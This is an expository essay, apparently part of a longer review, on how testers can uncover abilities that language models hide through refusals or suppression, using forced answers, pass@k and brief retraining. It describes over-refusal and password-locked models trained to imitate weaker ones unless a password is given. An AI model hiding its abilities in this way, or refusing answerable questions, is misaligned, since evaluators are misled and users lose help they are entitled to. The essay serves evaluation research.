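Researchers often disagree about whether an easier version of a test still measures the same ability. One well-known disagreement began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). In this study, Apple researchers examined how large reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, handle puzzles of increasing size.

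One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. This is because the player must move all the smaller disks twice, first off the largest disk and then back on top of it once it has moved.

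The models had to write out every move. Their accuracy fell gradually as the puzzles grew and then dropped to almost zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although most were far below their 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have a fundamental limit in their ability to reason about complex problems.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test had confused reasoning with writing out long answers. He estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, which gives the following lengths:

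| Disks | Moves | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A list of moves for 13 or more disks would not fit within 64,000 tokens. But most models failed with fewer than 9 disks, when the list was still short. Lawsen argued that these models were choosing to stop early, and cited a reproduction posted on Twitter in which a model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A grader would mark such a response wrong even if every move in it were right.

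He then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. He also pointed out that the study had marked models wrong for failing to solve some River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

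Lawsen later described his comment as a joke, and he credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The comment's second version corrects an error in the token formula and the assumption that models write out the whole list at every step of their reasoning.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and accuracy still collapsed. In the 8-disk puzzle, models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of the 255 required. This is strong evidence that early stopping isn't the whole explanation, because a model that only stops early leaves a list of moves that is correct up to that point.

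The River Crossing results are even harder to explain by length. Models mostly failed on puzzles with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 5-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training. Whatever the reason, these failures are the best evidence in the dispute that the models lack an ability.

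They also objected to using a program as the answer. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common, so a model could reproduce one from memory without being able to work through the moves. This shortcut in the easier version makes the paired test unreliable. A fairer version might ask for a program that solves an unfamiliar puzzle with similar rules.

In the Apple study, models given the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it, which suggests that finding the method was not their main difficulty. A model that has the method can still fail by making occasional errors. If it gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of completing 31 moves without error is about 73 per cent, but its chance of completing 255 is only about 8 per cent.

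Occasional slips may not explain all of the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12, whereas a constant error rate would put the first mistake at a similar point in both. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, slightly earlier than before, when it always chose its most likely next token, which removes the randomness of ordinary sampling.

The main disagreement is therefore that Shojaee and colleagues treat carrying out hundreds of steps accurately as part of reasoning, while Lawsen treats it as the separate task of typing out the answer. To find out whether a model can plan, a tester should accept a program or a description of the method, provided that the model can't have memorised it. The tester should require the full list of steps if the aim is to find out whether the model can follow a long procedure reliably.

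*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 re-examination of the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles, interprets the decline in written reasoning as a sign that the models implicitly recognised that they could not finish. This would resemble abstention, but a shorter response alone can't show whether a model gave up or ran out of useful steps.

Reinforcement learning is also unlikely to be the sole cause of the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with standard counterparts, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The standard models also collapsed, and on smaller puzzles. The extra training that produced long reasoning seems to have delayed the collapse until larger puzzles.

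### When answer options help and when they hurt

Hu and Frank treated choosing between given answers as less demanding than writing one. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found a case where choosing was more demanding. They used HiToM, a test of nested beliefs, such as where one character thinks another thinks an object is. The answer is always a word from the story, so a tester can remove the answer options and still grade the response easily.

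| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 48.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, non-reasoning mode | 55.7% | 51.0% |

Qwen3-8B, a small model, uses the same parameters whether or not it reasons before answering. Removing the answer options raised its score by almost 15 points when it reasoned first and lowered it by almost 5 when it did not. The effect of the options therefore depended on how the model reached its answer, not only on what it had learned.

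Gong and colleagues attribute this to how the models used the options. One question listed 15 containers as options. In the examples they examined, a reasoning model given options tended to go through the list looking for reasons to support each candidate, but without them it followed the story step by step. The non-reasoning mode seems to have relied on the list to narrow down the possible answers.

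The length limit may also have contributed. Gong and colleagues capped most responses at 2,048 tokens, which is very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses on HiToM clustered at this length, so the limit may have cut off many of them before the model gave an answer. If the options made the model write more, removing the options would raise the score by reducing truncation, even if the model reasoned no better.

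When Gong and colleagues ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score on HiToM with options rose from 48.1 to 70.6 per cent. They take this as evidence that long reasoning harms performance on such questions. The score may also have risen because the model now had room to answer before reaching the limit. Counting truncated responses separately would help to decide between these explanations. Either way, much of the model's low score was not due to an inability to track beliefs.

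Answer options were more useful on two other theory-of-mind tests, ToMATO and ToMBench, where questions often have many reasonable answers. When Gong and colleagues had models reason before seeing the options, scores improved on HiToM but not on these two. A model asked why one child smiled at another may settle on a sensible explanation that is not listed. The options show what kind of answer the question requires, and without them the model must also guess what the test's author had in mind.

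In mathematics, answer options can let a model check answers instead of solving the problem. If the acid problem offers 5, 15, 18 and 25 litres, a model can add each amount to the original 10 litres and find that only 15 makes the 3 litres of acid equal 12 per cent of the total. A model that succeeds this way may still be unable to find the answer without options. If a model tends to decline, options may also make it easier for it to commit to an answer, as the reworded question did for GPT-4.

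Answer options are thus likely to lower the demand when a question is vague, when the model struggles to write an answer in the right form, or when checking is easier than solving. They are likely to raise it when the answer is already in the text and the list adds many plausible distractors. The same small model can gain or lose from options depending on its mode, so a tester should run the same questions with and without them and allow enough tokens for each. The tester should also account for guessing, because a random guess is right a quarter of the time with four options but almost never without them.

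## Asking the same model again in ways that require an answer

A tester can also keep the questions as they are and change the request. In the 200-question example, the tester can ask the 100 declined questions again, first saying that guessing is allowed, then adding worked examples, then removing the option to decline, and finally sampling many responses to each question. Each step makes refusals less likely, but it also makes a model with no hidden ability more likely to produce right answers.

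Two control runs make the results easier to interpret. The first repeats the original prompt on the 100 questions the model had not answered, because it samples its responses and may answer some of them on a second try. Only improvement beyond that is due to the new prompt. The second tries each new prompt on the 100 questions the model had already answered. If the score on those falls from 60 to 45, the prompt has changed more than the model's willingness to answer.

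### Permission to guess

Sometimes the original prompt encourages refusals. In an extreme case from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models were given the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in two phases. The second prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and an instruction to choose "5" when no option was clearly correct, although every question had a correct answer. A model that declines under such a prompt may only be following the warning, and deleting the warning could be enough to get an answer.

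Telling a model that it may guess gives it no information about the solution. If it then starts answering and scores well above chance, it most likely already had some of the ability and had been declining out of caution. If nothing changes, the tester learns much less, because the permission may not have addressed the reason for the refusal. For example, "a guess is fine" doesn't address a refusal prompted by a mention of corrosive chemicals. The model may also decline so habitually that one added sentence makes no difference.

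A single instruction can sometimes change a model's behavior considerably, as a test of emotional support shows. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had large models hold short conversations with a simulated user in 30 scenarios. Each model did this once with a default prompt and once with an added instruction to reflect and validate, and to advise only if asked. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on whether the model held back advice the user didn't want.

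GPT-5 scored 5.91 by default and 9.32 with the instruction. Its average gain over the 26 scenarios with usable results was 3.46 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.71 to 4.19). Its predecessor GPT-4.1, which already scored 8.27 by default, gained only 0.75 points, which could be due to chance. When two other models were used as judges, GPT-5's gain was only 1.67 and 1.50 points, mainly because they scored its default behaviour much higher. The evidence that GPT-5 improved is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it improved.

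Huang and colleagues argue that one instruction could not have restored a lost ability, so GPT-5 must have had it all along. In the main text they call the drop from GPT-4.1 a "training-induced suppression". But in the appendix they explicitly limit their claim to the model's behaviour, because nobody can test a claim about its training without access to that training.

They measured advice-giving, and the result may not carry over to reasoning. One sentence can almost fully describe holding back advice, but any sentence that described solving the acid problem as fully would give away the method.

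The study also illustrates why the tester should keep the model fixed. Huang and colleagues had earlier claimed that reasoning modes make models worse at holding back advice, because three separate reasoning models scored about two or more points below their chat counterparts. They withdrew the claim after switching reasoning on and off within each of 11 models, where the average change was only +0.17, with an interval that included zero.

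Other prompts have had far less effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried to make 11 frontier models decline more often. Each prompt set the score at 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. A control prompt left out the scoring. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medicine) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

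At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than about 99 per cent sure. A model that answered everything and got 90 per cent right would average −9.1 points per question, whereas declining everything would score 0. Yet the models almost never declined on GSM8K. On the 1,273 MedQA questions, no model declined any question at any penalty, although the models got between 6 and 36 per cent wrong.

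GPQA was a partial exception. GPT-4o declined to answer 4.91 per cent of the questions in the control version and 20.76 per cent at a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek-Chat's rate rose from 1.56 to 10.94 per cent. The models were much less accurate on this test, which may have made their uncertainty easier to act on.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewarded any answer over none. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't vary the training, and the models may also have been poor at judging which of their answers were wrong. In one GSM8K response, though, DeepSeek-V3 did express doubt. It noted that a salary problem was ambiguous and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong number.

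If a penalty of 100 points barely makes most models start declining, a sentence permitting guesses may not stop another model from refusing too much. If the model keeps refusing after such a prompt, the tester can't conclude that it lacks the ability, because the refusals may still be trained in.

Getting an answer with a new prompt doesn't show what caused the earlier refusal. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a model that analysed outside companies but repeatedly declined similar requests about its own provider. The evidence is a single 86-turn dialogue, and Lee makes no causal claim about training. Other researchers study refusal by examining the model's internal representations.

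### Worked examples

The prompt can also include several solved problems before the test problem. After a series of answered questions, the model is more likely to continue with another answer than with a refusal. The solved problems also show what form the answer should take. Examples may therefore work when telling the model it may guess does not.

A gain is harder to interpret, however, because the model may learn the method from the examples. A model that solves the acid problem after reading three solved dilution problems might be using a method it just read. To check, the tester can instead use solved problems about train timetables, which show the model that it should answer and in what format, but not how to solve dilution problems. If these raise the score as much as the dilution examples do, the model probably didn't need to learn the method.

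In a multiple-choice test, the examples should also use each answer letter equally often. Otherwise the model may copy the most common letter, and its score will depend on how often that letter is right.

Worked examples can fail to help for reasons unrelated to ability. They make the prompt longer and require the model to work out what they have in common. In Hu and Frank's tests, extra demands like these tended to reduce small models' performance most. The prompts that Mohamadi and colleagues print contain no worked examples, so their result doesn't show whether examples would have changed how often the models declined.

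### Removing the option to decline

A tester can go further and remove the option to decline. In a multiple-choice test, the tester can delete the "I don't know" option and require a letter. The tester can also begin the response with words such as "The answer is" and have the model continue. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) similarly opens the reasoning block for the model, which widened the measured gap between two versions of a 9-billion-parameter model from 9.7 to 35.4 points. The forced response should still leave room for working.

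Suppose the tester requires answers to the 100 declined questions and the model gets 55 right, a forced-answer accuracy of 55 per cent. With the 60 it had already got right, its total is 115 out of 200, or 57.5 per cent. The raw score of 30 per cent left out nearly half of the questions the model could answer correctly.

If the model gets only 26 of the 100 repeated questions right, its full-test score still rises from 30 to 43 per cent. But random guessing among four options would get about 25 right, so guessing alone can explain the rise, and the higher score doesn't show hidden ability.

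The usual chance correction assumes that the model knows a share K of the answers and guesses evenly among m options on the rest. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) makes the same assumption in its analysis of multiple-choice tests. Accuracy A is then the share known plus the lucky guesses:

A = K + (1 − K)/m, so K = (A − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m)

With four options and 55 per cent accuracy, K is (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75, or 40 per cent. On a 100-question test, this means the model could answer about 40 questions and guessed 15 of the other 60 correctly. With n questions, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the accuracy A is A ± 1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/n). Applying the correction for guessing to both ends gives an interval for K.

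| Result on the 100 declined questions | 55 right | 26 right |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-answer accuracy (95% interval) | 55% (45–65%) | 26% (17–35%) |
| Share known after chance correction (95% interval) | 40% (27–53%) | 1% (0–13%) |
| Full-test accuracy | 57.5% | 43% |

The model could have known as many as 13 of the 100 answers and still produced the results in the right-hand column. A model that knew exactly 10 and guessed the rest would average 32.5 right. Random guessing alone produces 34 or more right answers about 3 per cent of the time, so a tester might require at least 34 before claiming hidden ability. That tester would miss the model that knew 10 more often than not. Asking more questions would narrow the range of how many answers the model might have known.

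The assumption that the model guesses evenly among the options can also be wrong. A model that rules out two options and guesses between the other two gets 50 per cent, and the correction would count a third of the answers as known. A model that always picks B when unsure will score well if B is often right. Shuffling the options removes the advantage of always picking B but not the effect of ruling out options, so it is safer to read K as a measure of useful information than as a count of solved problems.

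*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) applies the correction to true-or-false questions that models had declined by choosing "Unknown". When that option was removed, accuracy (A) ranged from 52.5 to 83.4 per cent across six combinations of model and dataset. With two options, the formula for the known share (K) is K = 2A − 1, so the known share of the declined questions ranged from about 5 to 67 per cent, with a pooled figure of about 32 per cent.

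The result was much more discouraging for a small model, Qwen3-8B, trained to answer questions from retrieved documents. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports that when the model had to answer the questions it would have declined, it got 10.94 per cent right, compared with 53.84 per cent of those it chose to answer. The questions were open-ended, so chance contributed very little. Most of the questions it declined were ones it could not answer. But the documents may have lacked the necessary facts, so the result is weaker evidence about reasoning problems that contain everything the model needs.

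### Sampling many times

One forced answer can miss an ability that the model shows only occasionally. Testers therefore sample many responses and calculate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k is right. The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). If a tester collects n responses to a question and c of them are right, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

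C(n, k) is the number of sets of k responses that can be drawn from the n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those sets that contain only wrong responses. With eight responses, two of them right, there are 70 possible sets of four. Fifteen contain no right answer, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79 per cent. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated experiments. The simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the share of right responses, gives results that are too low on average. The formula is correct for the model's true success rate, but an estimate of p from a few samples is noisy, and an estimate that is too low reduces the result more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it. If the true rate were 25 per cent, pass@4 would be 68 per cent, but the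 simpler calculation would average only about 61 per cent over many batches of eight responses.

On a multiple-choice test, pass@k quickly stops measuring ability as k grows. A random guess among four options is wrong 75 per cent of the time, so the chance that 16 guesses include a right one is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 99 per cent. A model that guessed at random would get credit for about 99 of the 100 declined questions. Comparing the score with this guessing baseline hardly helps, because a perfect model would beat it by only about one point.

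For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison between the small model Qwen3-8B-Base and a further-trained version of it. Guessing is less likely to succeed on open-answer questions, but it still can. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a mathematics test set with only 30 possible answers, on which a base model reached a pass@k of 100 per cent after 8,192 tries. Guessing evenly among 30 values would produce a correct answer within 100 tries about 97 per cent of the time. A tester should therefore estimate how often guessing would succeed on open questions too, and choose k well below the number of tries at which it nearly always succeeds.

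Someone also has to check the reasoning in the successful responses, or at least in a random selection of them, because a model can reach the right answer by a wrong method. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses pass@8 to test whether a correct reasoning path exists among a model's likely outputs, but counts a response as a success when its final answer is correct. In the acid problem, a model could reach 15 by halving the 30 in "30 per cent", which would raise pass@k without showing any understanding of dilution.

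Another control is to require repeated success. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model guessing at random on the same five-option question ten times would get six or more right only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The tester should shuffle the options between attempts, or a model that always picks B will look consistently right whenever B is correct. A model with a weak but real ability may fail this strict standard.

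If sampling finds no right answers, the result sets an upper limit on the model's success rate. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, sampled 256 responses per question from models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. If all 256 are wrong, the success rate is below about 1.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because a higher rate would produce at least one right answer more than 95 per cent of the time. A model with a success rate of 0.5 per cent would still have about a 28 per cent chance of getting all 256 wrong.

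Refusals make that limit much weaker. If the model declines in 250 of the 256 responses and gets the other six wrong, it still gives a right answer less than 1.2 per cent of the time under that prompt. But the tester has seen only six attempts, and six failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 39 per cent when the model does attempt an answer. To learn more about a model that nearly always declines, the tester has to take the samples with a prompt that requires an answer.

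## Brief retraining as a test of suppressed ability

If a small model still fails when the prompt requires an answer and the tester takes hundreds of samples, the tester can train it slightly more and test it again. Training proceeds in updates, each of which adjusts the model's parameters a little using a small batch of examples. If five updates bring back a skill that normally takes hundreds to teach, the model almost certainly had the skill already, and something was suppressing it in the responses.

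The rival explanation is that the retraining taught the skill. Suppose a model declines 100 four-option questions. When it has to answer them, it gets 26 right, about what guessing would produce, and after retraining on worked solutions it gets 80 right. The model may already have had a method that it wasn't using, or it may have learned one from the solutions. The longer the retraining, the more plausible it is that the model learned the method from it.

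### Separating recovery from teaching

The retraining problems should be new to the model and absent from the test, because otherwise the model could score well by recalling answers. It could still learn a general method from new problems, so the tester also needs a comparison model.

The most informative comparison is a similar model that never had the skill. If it stays near chance after the same five updates while the suspect model reaches 80, five updates are too few to teach the skill. A second comparison model, which has the skill and shows it normally, provides a target score for the suspect model. If retraining raises the second model's score too, some of the suspect model's gain is ordinary improvement.

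The tester can also leave the tested subject out of the retraining data. If a model starts solving dilution problems after training on carefully reasoned answers to history questions, those answers can't have supplied the method.

Finally, the tester should write down in advance how much recovery, within how many updates, will count as suppression. Once the results are known, it is too easy to choose a threshold that fits them.

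### Wrappers and passwords

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using tiny models whose skills they controlled. In one experiment, they trained a model to count how often the letter *a* appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that often contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could succeed on those strings by counting *a* as before and adding one.

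Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for a small change of this kind laid over an existing skill. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment), removing 5 to 15 neurons made the models better at counting *a* again and worse at counting *b*, so the original skill was still there.

They also trained the models on the original task again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Models whose original training had included plenty of practice with *b* recovered within 100 to 1,000 updates, and those with very little practice took about 3,000. A comparison model that had only learned to count *b* needed about 4,500 updates to learn to count *a*, and learned only at the higher learning rate. Recovering the ability was therefore faster than learning it for the first time, but not much faster for the models with very little practice.

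In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues trained models to write short children's stories with features such as plot twists, fine-tuned them to avoid twists, and then retrained them to write twists again. The comparison model had never seen a twist in its original training. After fine-tuning, the share of stories with a twist had fallen to 12 per cent in two of the six models, the same as in the comparison model.

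| Updates of retraining | Two models that had stopped writing twists | Model that never learned twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% and 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% and 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% and 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% and 81% | 81% |

The comparison model had caught up by 3,000 updates, so a test done only at that point could not have distinguished recovering the skill from learning it. The early gap is also uncertain, because nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each came from a small number of stories.

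In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid skills in models that mostly had about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to respond well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. This let them measure the hidden skill with the password, then check how much of it retraining recovered without the password.

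On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training many times on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. A tester who wants to recover reasoning ability should therefore retrain on worked solutions and not just on final answers.

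Retraining also recovered ability in subjects outside the retraining data. Training on one category of mathematics problems unlocked the others, and subjects with separate passwords often unlocked together, although those locks were already weaker. But training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the rest. So a model may still have a skill even if retraining on other subjects fails to recover it.

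Poor demonstrations also limited recovery. When an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the demonstrations, the locked models ended up better than that model but often well below their own hidden level, however many demonstrations they got. Their remaining errors would have looked like missing ability to a tester without the password.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It recovered most of the hidden performance in coding but worked less well in mathematics. There, the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that rarely solved anything, so there were few right answers to reward. A model that declines every question would give no right answers, so demonstrations are a better starting point for testing refusals.

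A password lock may be easier to undo than suppression that arises by itself, because the model only has to follow a simple rule and the researchers had usually trained the hidden skill to a high level beforehand. They checked one part of this concern with models of 18 million parameters that learned a toy task with the lock in place from the start. These models could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many examples as models locked after learning the task.

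### A small model that lost its reasoning by accident

One common way to teach models to reason is to train them repeatedly on a small set of worked solutions. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, September 2026) examined whether this repetition makes a 9-billion-parameter model's reasoning more fragile when the model is later trained on something else. Nobody in this case had set out to hide the model's abilities.

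Qwen3.5-9B-Base already solved 94.7 per cent of 221 test problems from a collection of competition mathematics. Sheikh trained three copies on the model's own correct solutions to other problems, so the training taught them nothing new. Each copy got 140 updates of 32 examples. The first, the drilled copy, saw 579 solutions about eight times each. The second, the once-trained copy, saw 4,480 different solutions once each. The third, the fresh-solution copy, saw the same problems as the drilled copy, just as often, but with a different solution each time.

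All three then received further training unrelated to mathematics. The mildest version was one pass through 8,544 everyday instructions. Two harsher versions used only 20 updates but three times the learning rate, one on instructions and the other on puzzles whose training answers showed no working.

| Later training | Drilled | Once-trained | Fresh-solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
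| One pass through instructions | 86.0% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 20 harsher updates on instructions | 59.3% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| 20 harsher updates on bare answers | 22.5% | 94.8% | 94.2% |

The scores before later training did not predict the damage. The fresh-solution copy had just as few problems to learn from as the drilled copy but was not damaged, so the damage came from seeing the same texts repeatedly. The drilled copy's scores fell again in two further runs with new problems, though by widely varying amounts. Across four drilled sets, the harsher instruction training lowered the drilled copy's score by 12.6 to 61.1 points more than it lowered the once-trained copy's.

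The table shows what Sheikh calls forced accuracy. These models write their reasoning in a marked block before the answer, and in a forced test the tester opens that block for them. In a free test, the model can complete the prompt in any way. Forced accuracy is different from forced-answer accuracy, which concerns questions a model would otherwise decline.

After the harsher instruction training, no copy opened the block by itself, and none solved more than about a third of the problems. Opening the block for them brought the once-trained copy back to 94.7 per cent but the drilled one only to 59.3, which widened the gap between them from 9.7 to 35.4 points. Both copies had stopped reasoning on their own, which pulled their unaided scores down to a similar level and hid most of the difference. The drilled copy also had a problem that opening the block didn't fix.

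### What brought the reasoning back

Once the block was open, the drilled copy often stopped after a few lines or repeated itself. Sheikh therefore had the testing program extend any response that ended before 1,024 tokens or without a final answer in the required box. The program removed the end marker, added the word "Wait" and let the model continue, up to eight times.

Sheikh measured the effect by the drilled copy's extra loss, meaning how many more points it had lost since the end of its reasoning training than the once-trained copy had. After instruction training, the "Wait" prompts reduced this extra loss from 36.2 to 21.3 points, or by 41 per cent. After the bare-answer training, they reduced it only from 73.1 to 68.3 points, or by about 6.5 per cent. The prompts also slightly lowered the once-trained copy's scores, so Sheikh compared the two copies under the same rule.

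Sheikh registered in advance that the result would count as lost competence if at least half of the extra loss remained with the prompts. More than half remained in both cases, so by that criterion the model had lost the ability to reason through the problems.

A later experiment overturned that conclusion. Sheikh trained the damaged copies on the original base model's correct solutions, and the copies recovered very quickly. The problems weren't in the test, and no copy had trained on them before.

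| Attempt to restore the drilled copy | After harsher instruction training | After bare-answer training |
|---|---|---|
| Open the reasoning block | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Add "Wait" prompts | 71.7% | 26.1% |
| 1 update on reasoning | 84.7% | 51.0% |
| 5 updates on reasoning | 93.9% | 92.8% |
| 20 updates on reasoning | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| 20 updates on format, almost no mathematics | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| Once-trained copy, for comparison | 94.7% | 94.8% |

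Sheikh summarises recovery as R_k, the share of the gap to the once-trained copy that k updates close:

R_k = (a_k − a_0)/(a_ref − a_0)

Here a_0 is the damaged copy's accuracy before retraining, a_k is its accuracy after k updates, and a_ref is the once-trained copy's accuracy after the same later training. Five updates, which used only 160 examples, gave an R_5 of (93.9 − 59.3)/(94.7 − 59.3), or 0.98, after instruction training and 0.97 after bare-answer training. The measure works well here because the gaps are large. If a model were only 2 points below its comparison, a chance difference of 1 point would change R_k by 0.5.

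The once-trained copy got the same retraining after its own instruction training, and its score never moved by more than 0.6 points. The retraining therefore didn't improve an undamaged model. Sheikh had decided beforehand that an R_5 of at least 0.75 would mean that the later training had suppressed the reasoning without erasing it.

The last form of retraining addressed the possibility that mathematical solutions were teaching mathematics, so it used the base model's responses to chat prompts from sources outside mathematics. These responses showed how to open the block, reason, close the block and answer. After 20 updates, R_20 was 0.98 for the copy damaged by instructions and 0.97 for the one damaged by bare answers. About 1 to 1.5 per cent of the chat mix consisted of worked maths word problems, which would be six to ten of the 640 examples, far too few to be a likely source of competition-level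 skill.

Sheikh had promised that if this training closed half the gap, he or she would drop the claim that the copy had lost more than a habit. The training did, and Sheikh dropped the claim. The first criterion had also been set in advance, but its test was too weak to bring out the ability.

Another experiment in the study shows roughly how long it takes to teach the model a new skill. Sheikh trained copies to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. The base model solved only 0.2 per cent of these problems, and after 140 updates on 4,480 worked solutions, the best copy solved 66.3 per cent. In contrast, five updates had restored almost all of the drilled copy's performance in mathematics. The tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the gap is large enough that those five updates probably didn't teach the drilled copy mathematics afresh.

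The result also fits earlier findings. Sheikh cites a 2025 experiment on unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. In that experiment, the knowledge returned after brief fine-tuning on loosely related data.

### How much this shows about learned refusals

In Sheikh's study, supervised training caused the damage, both in the drilling and in the later stages. A separate arithmetic experiment included a model trained by RL, with its answers checked by a program. Twenty updates of bare-answer training lowered its accuracy only from 78.1 to 74.7 per cent, while two copies drilled on its solutions fell to 6.0 and 11.7 per cent. RL of this kind did not make the skill fragile, but the reward had never favoured declining to answer, so the experiment doesn't show what a reward for caution would do.

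The drilled copy's failures weren't refusals either. After the bare-answer training, its median response was 103 tokens, compared with 1,294 for the once-trained copy, and 40.3 per cent of its responses had no boxed answer, mostly because they stopped early. A habit of writing "I don't know" might be just as easy to undo, since it too can end a response before the reasoning starts, but Sheikh didn't test that.

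Recovery may also have been easier because Sheikh trained adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a model while its original parameters stay fixed. The damaged copy therefore still contained the original model, which could solve the problems. Full fine-tuning changes all the parameters and could overwrite more of the skill. Sheikh points out that recovery might then take longer, but the study did not test this.

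Even a fast recovery in scores wouldn't show what caused the refusals, because retraining on worked solutions makes a model more likely to answer, whether it learned to refuse from demonstrations or from rewards.

A failed test is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning can fail to teach a model some of the examples it trains on. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested fine-tuned models on their training examples, asking each one several times as a multiple-choice question. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3 per cent of examples remained unlearned, meaning the models almost never picked the right option even though training had converged.

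Xue and colleagues identify five reasons a model may fail to learn a training example. The model may lack knowledge that the example depends on, which would be a real deficit. The example may also contradict what the model learned in pre-training or conflict with other examples, later examples may overwrite it, or the training may include too little practice with a rare or complicated pattern. If retraining doesn't improve the model's score, the tester should therefore check whether the model can reproduce the retraining examples. If it can't, the training itself may have failed, and the result is weak evidence about whether the model had the ability before.

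### Eliciting and creating an ability

In May 2026, Li and Liu proposed a general way to distinguish bringing out an ability from teaching one. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice, within a finite budget. Training *elicits* a capability if it makes behaviours already in that set more likely, and *creates* one if it adds new behaviours to the set. On this view, neither supervised fine-tuning nor RL is limited to one of these. Fine-tuning can create a capability when demonstrations supply solutions that the model would never have found, and RL can elicit one by making a rare right answer common.

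Li and Liu describe four situations. In the first, the model already produces the behaviour reliably. In the second, it produces the behaviour so rarely that many samples are needed to see it. Both of these are elicitation. Creation starts with the third, where the behaviour depends on a long series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. This case usually requires search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps. In the fourth, the behaviour is out of the model's reach, and training needs new information to produce it.

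Li and Liu's position paper has no experiments, and they say that accessible support has no single correct estimator. For a small model, the choice of token budget can change whether training counts as creating a capability or eliciting one. Sheikh's base model solved 0.2 per cent of the base-7 problems within 2,048 tokens, but with 8,192 tokens it solved 75 per cent of a small sample. The training that raised its score at the shorter limit therefore created a capability under the 2,048-token budget, but mostly elicited one under the 8,192-token budget.

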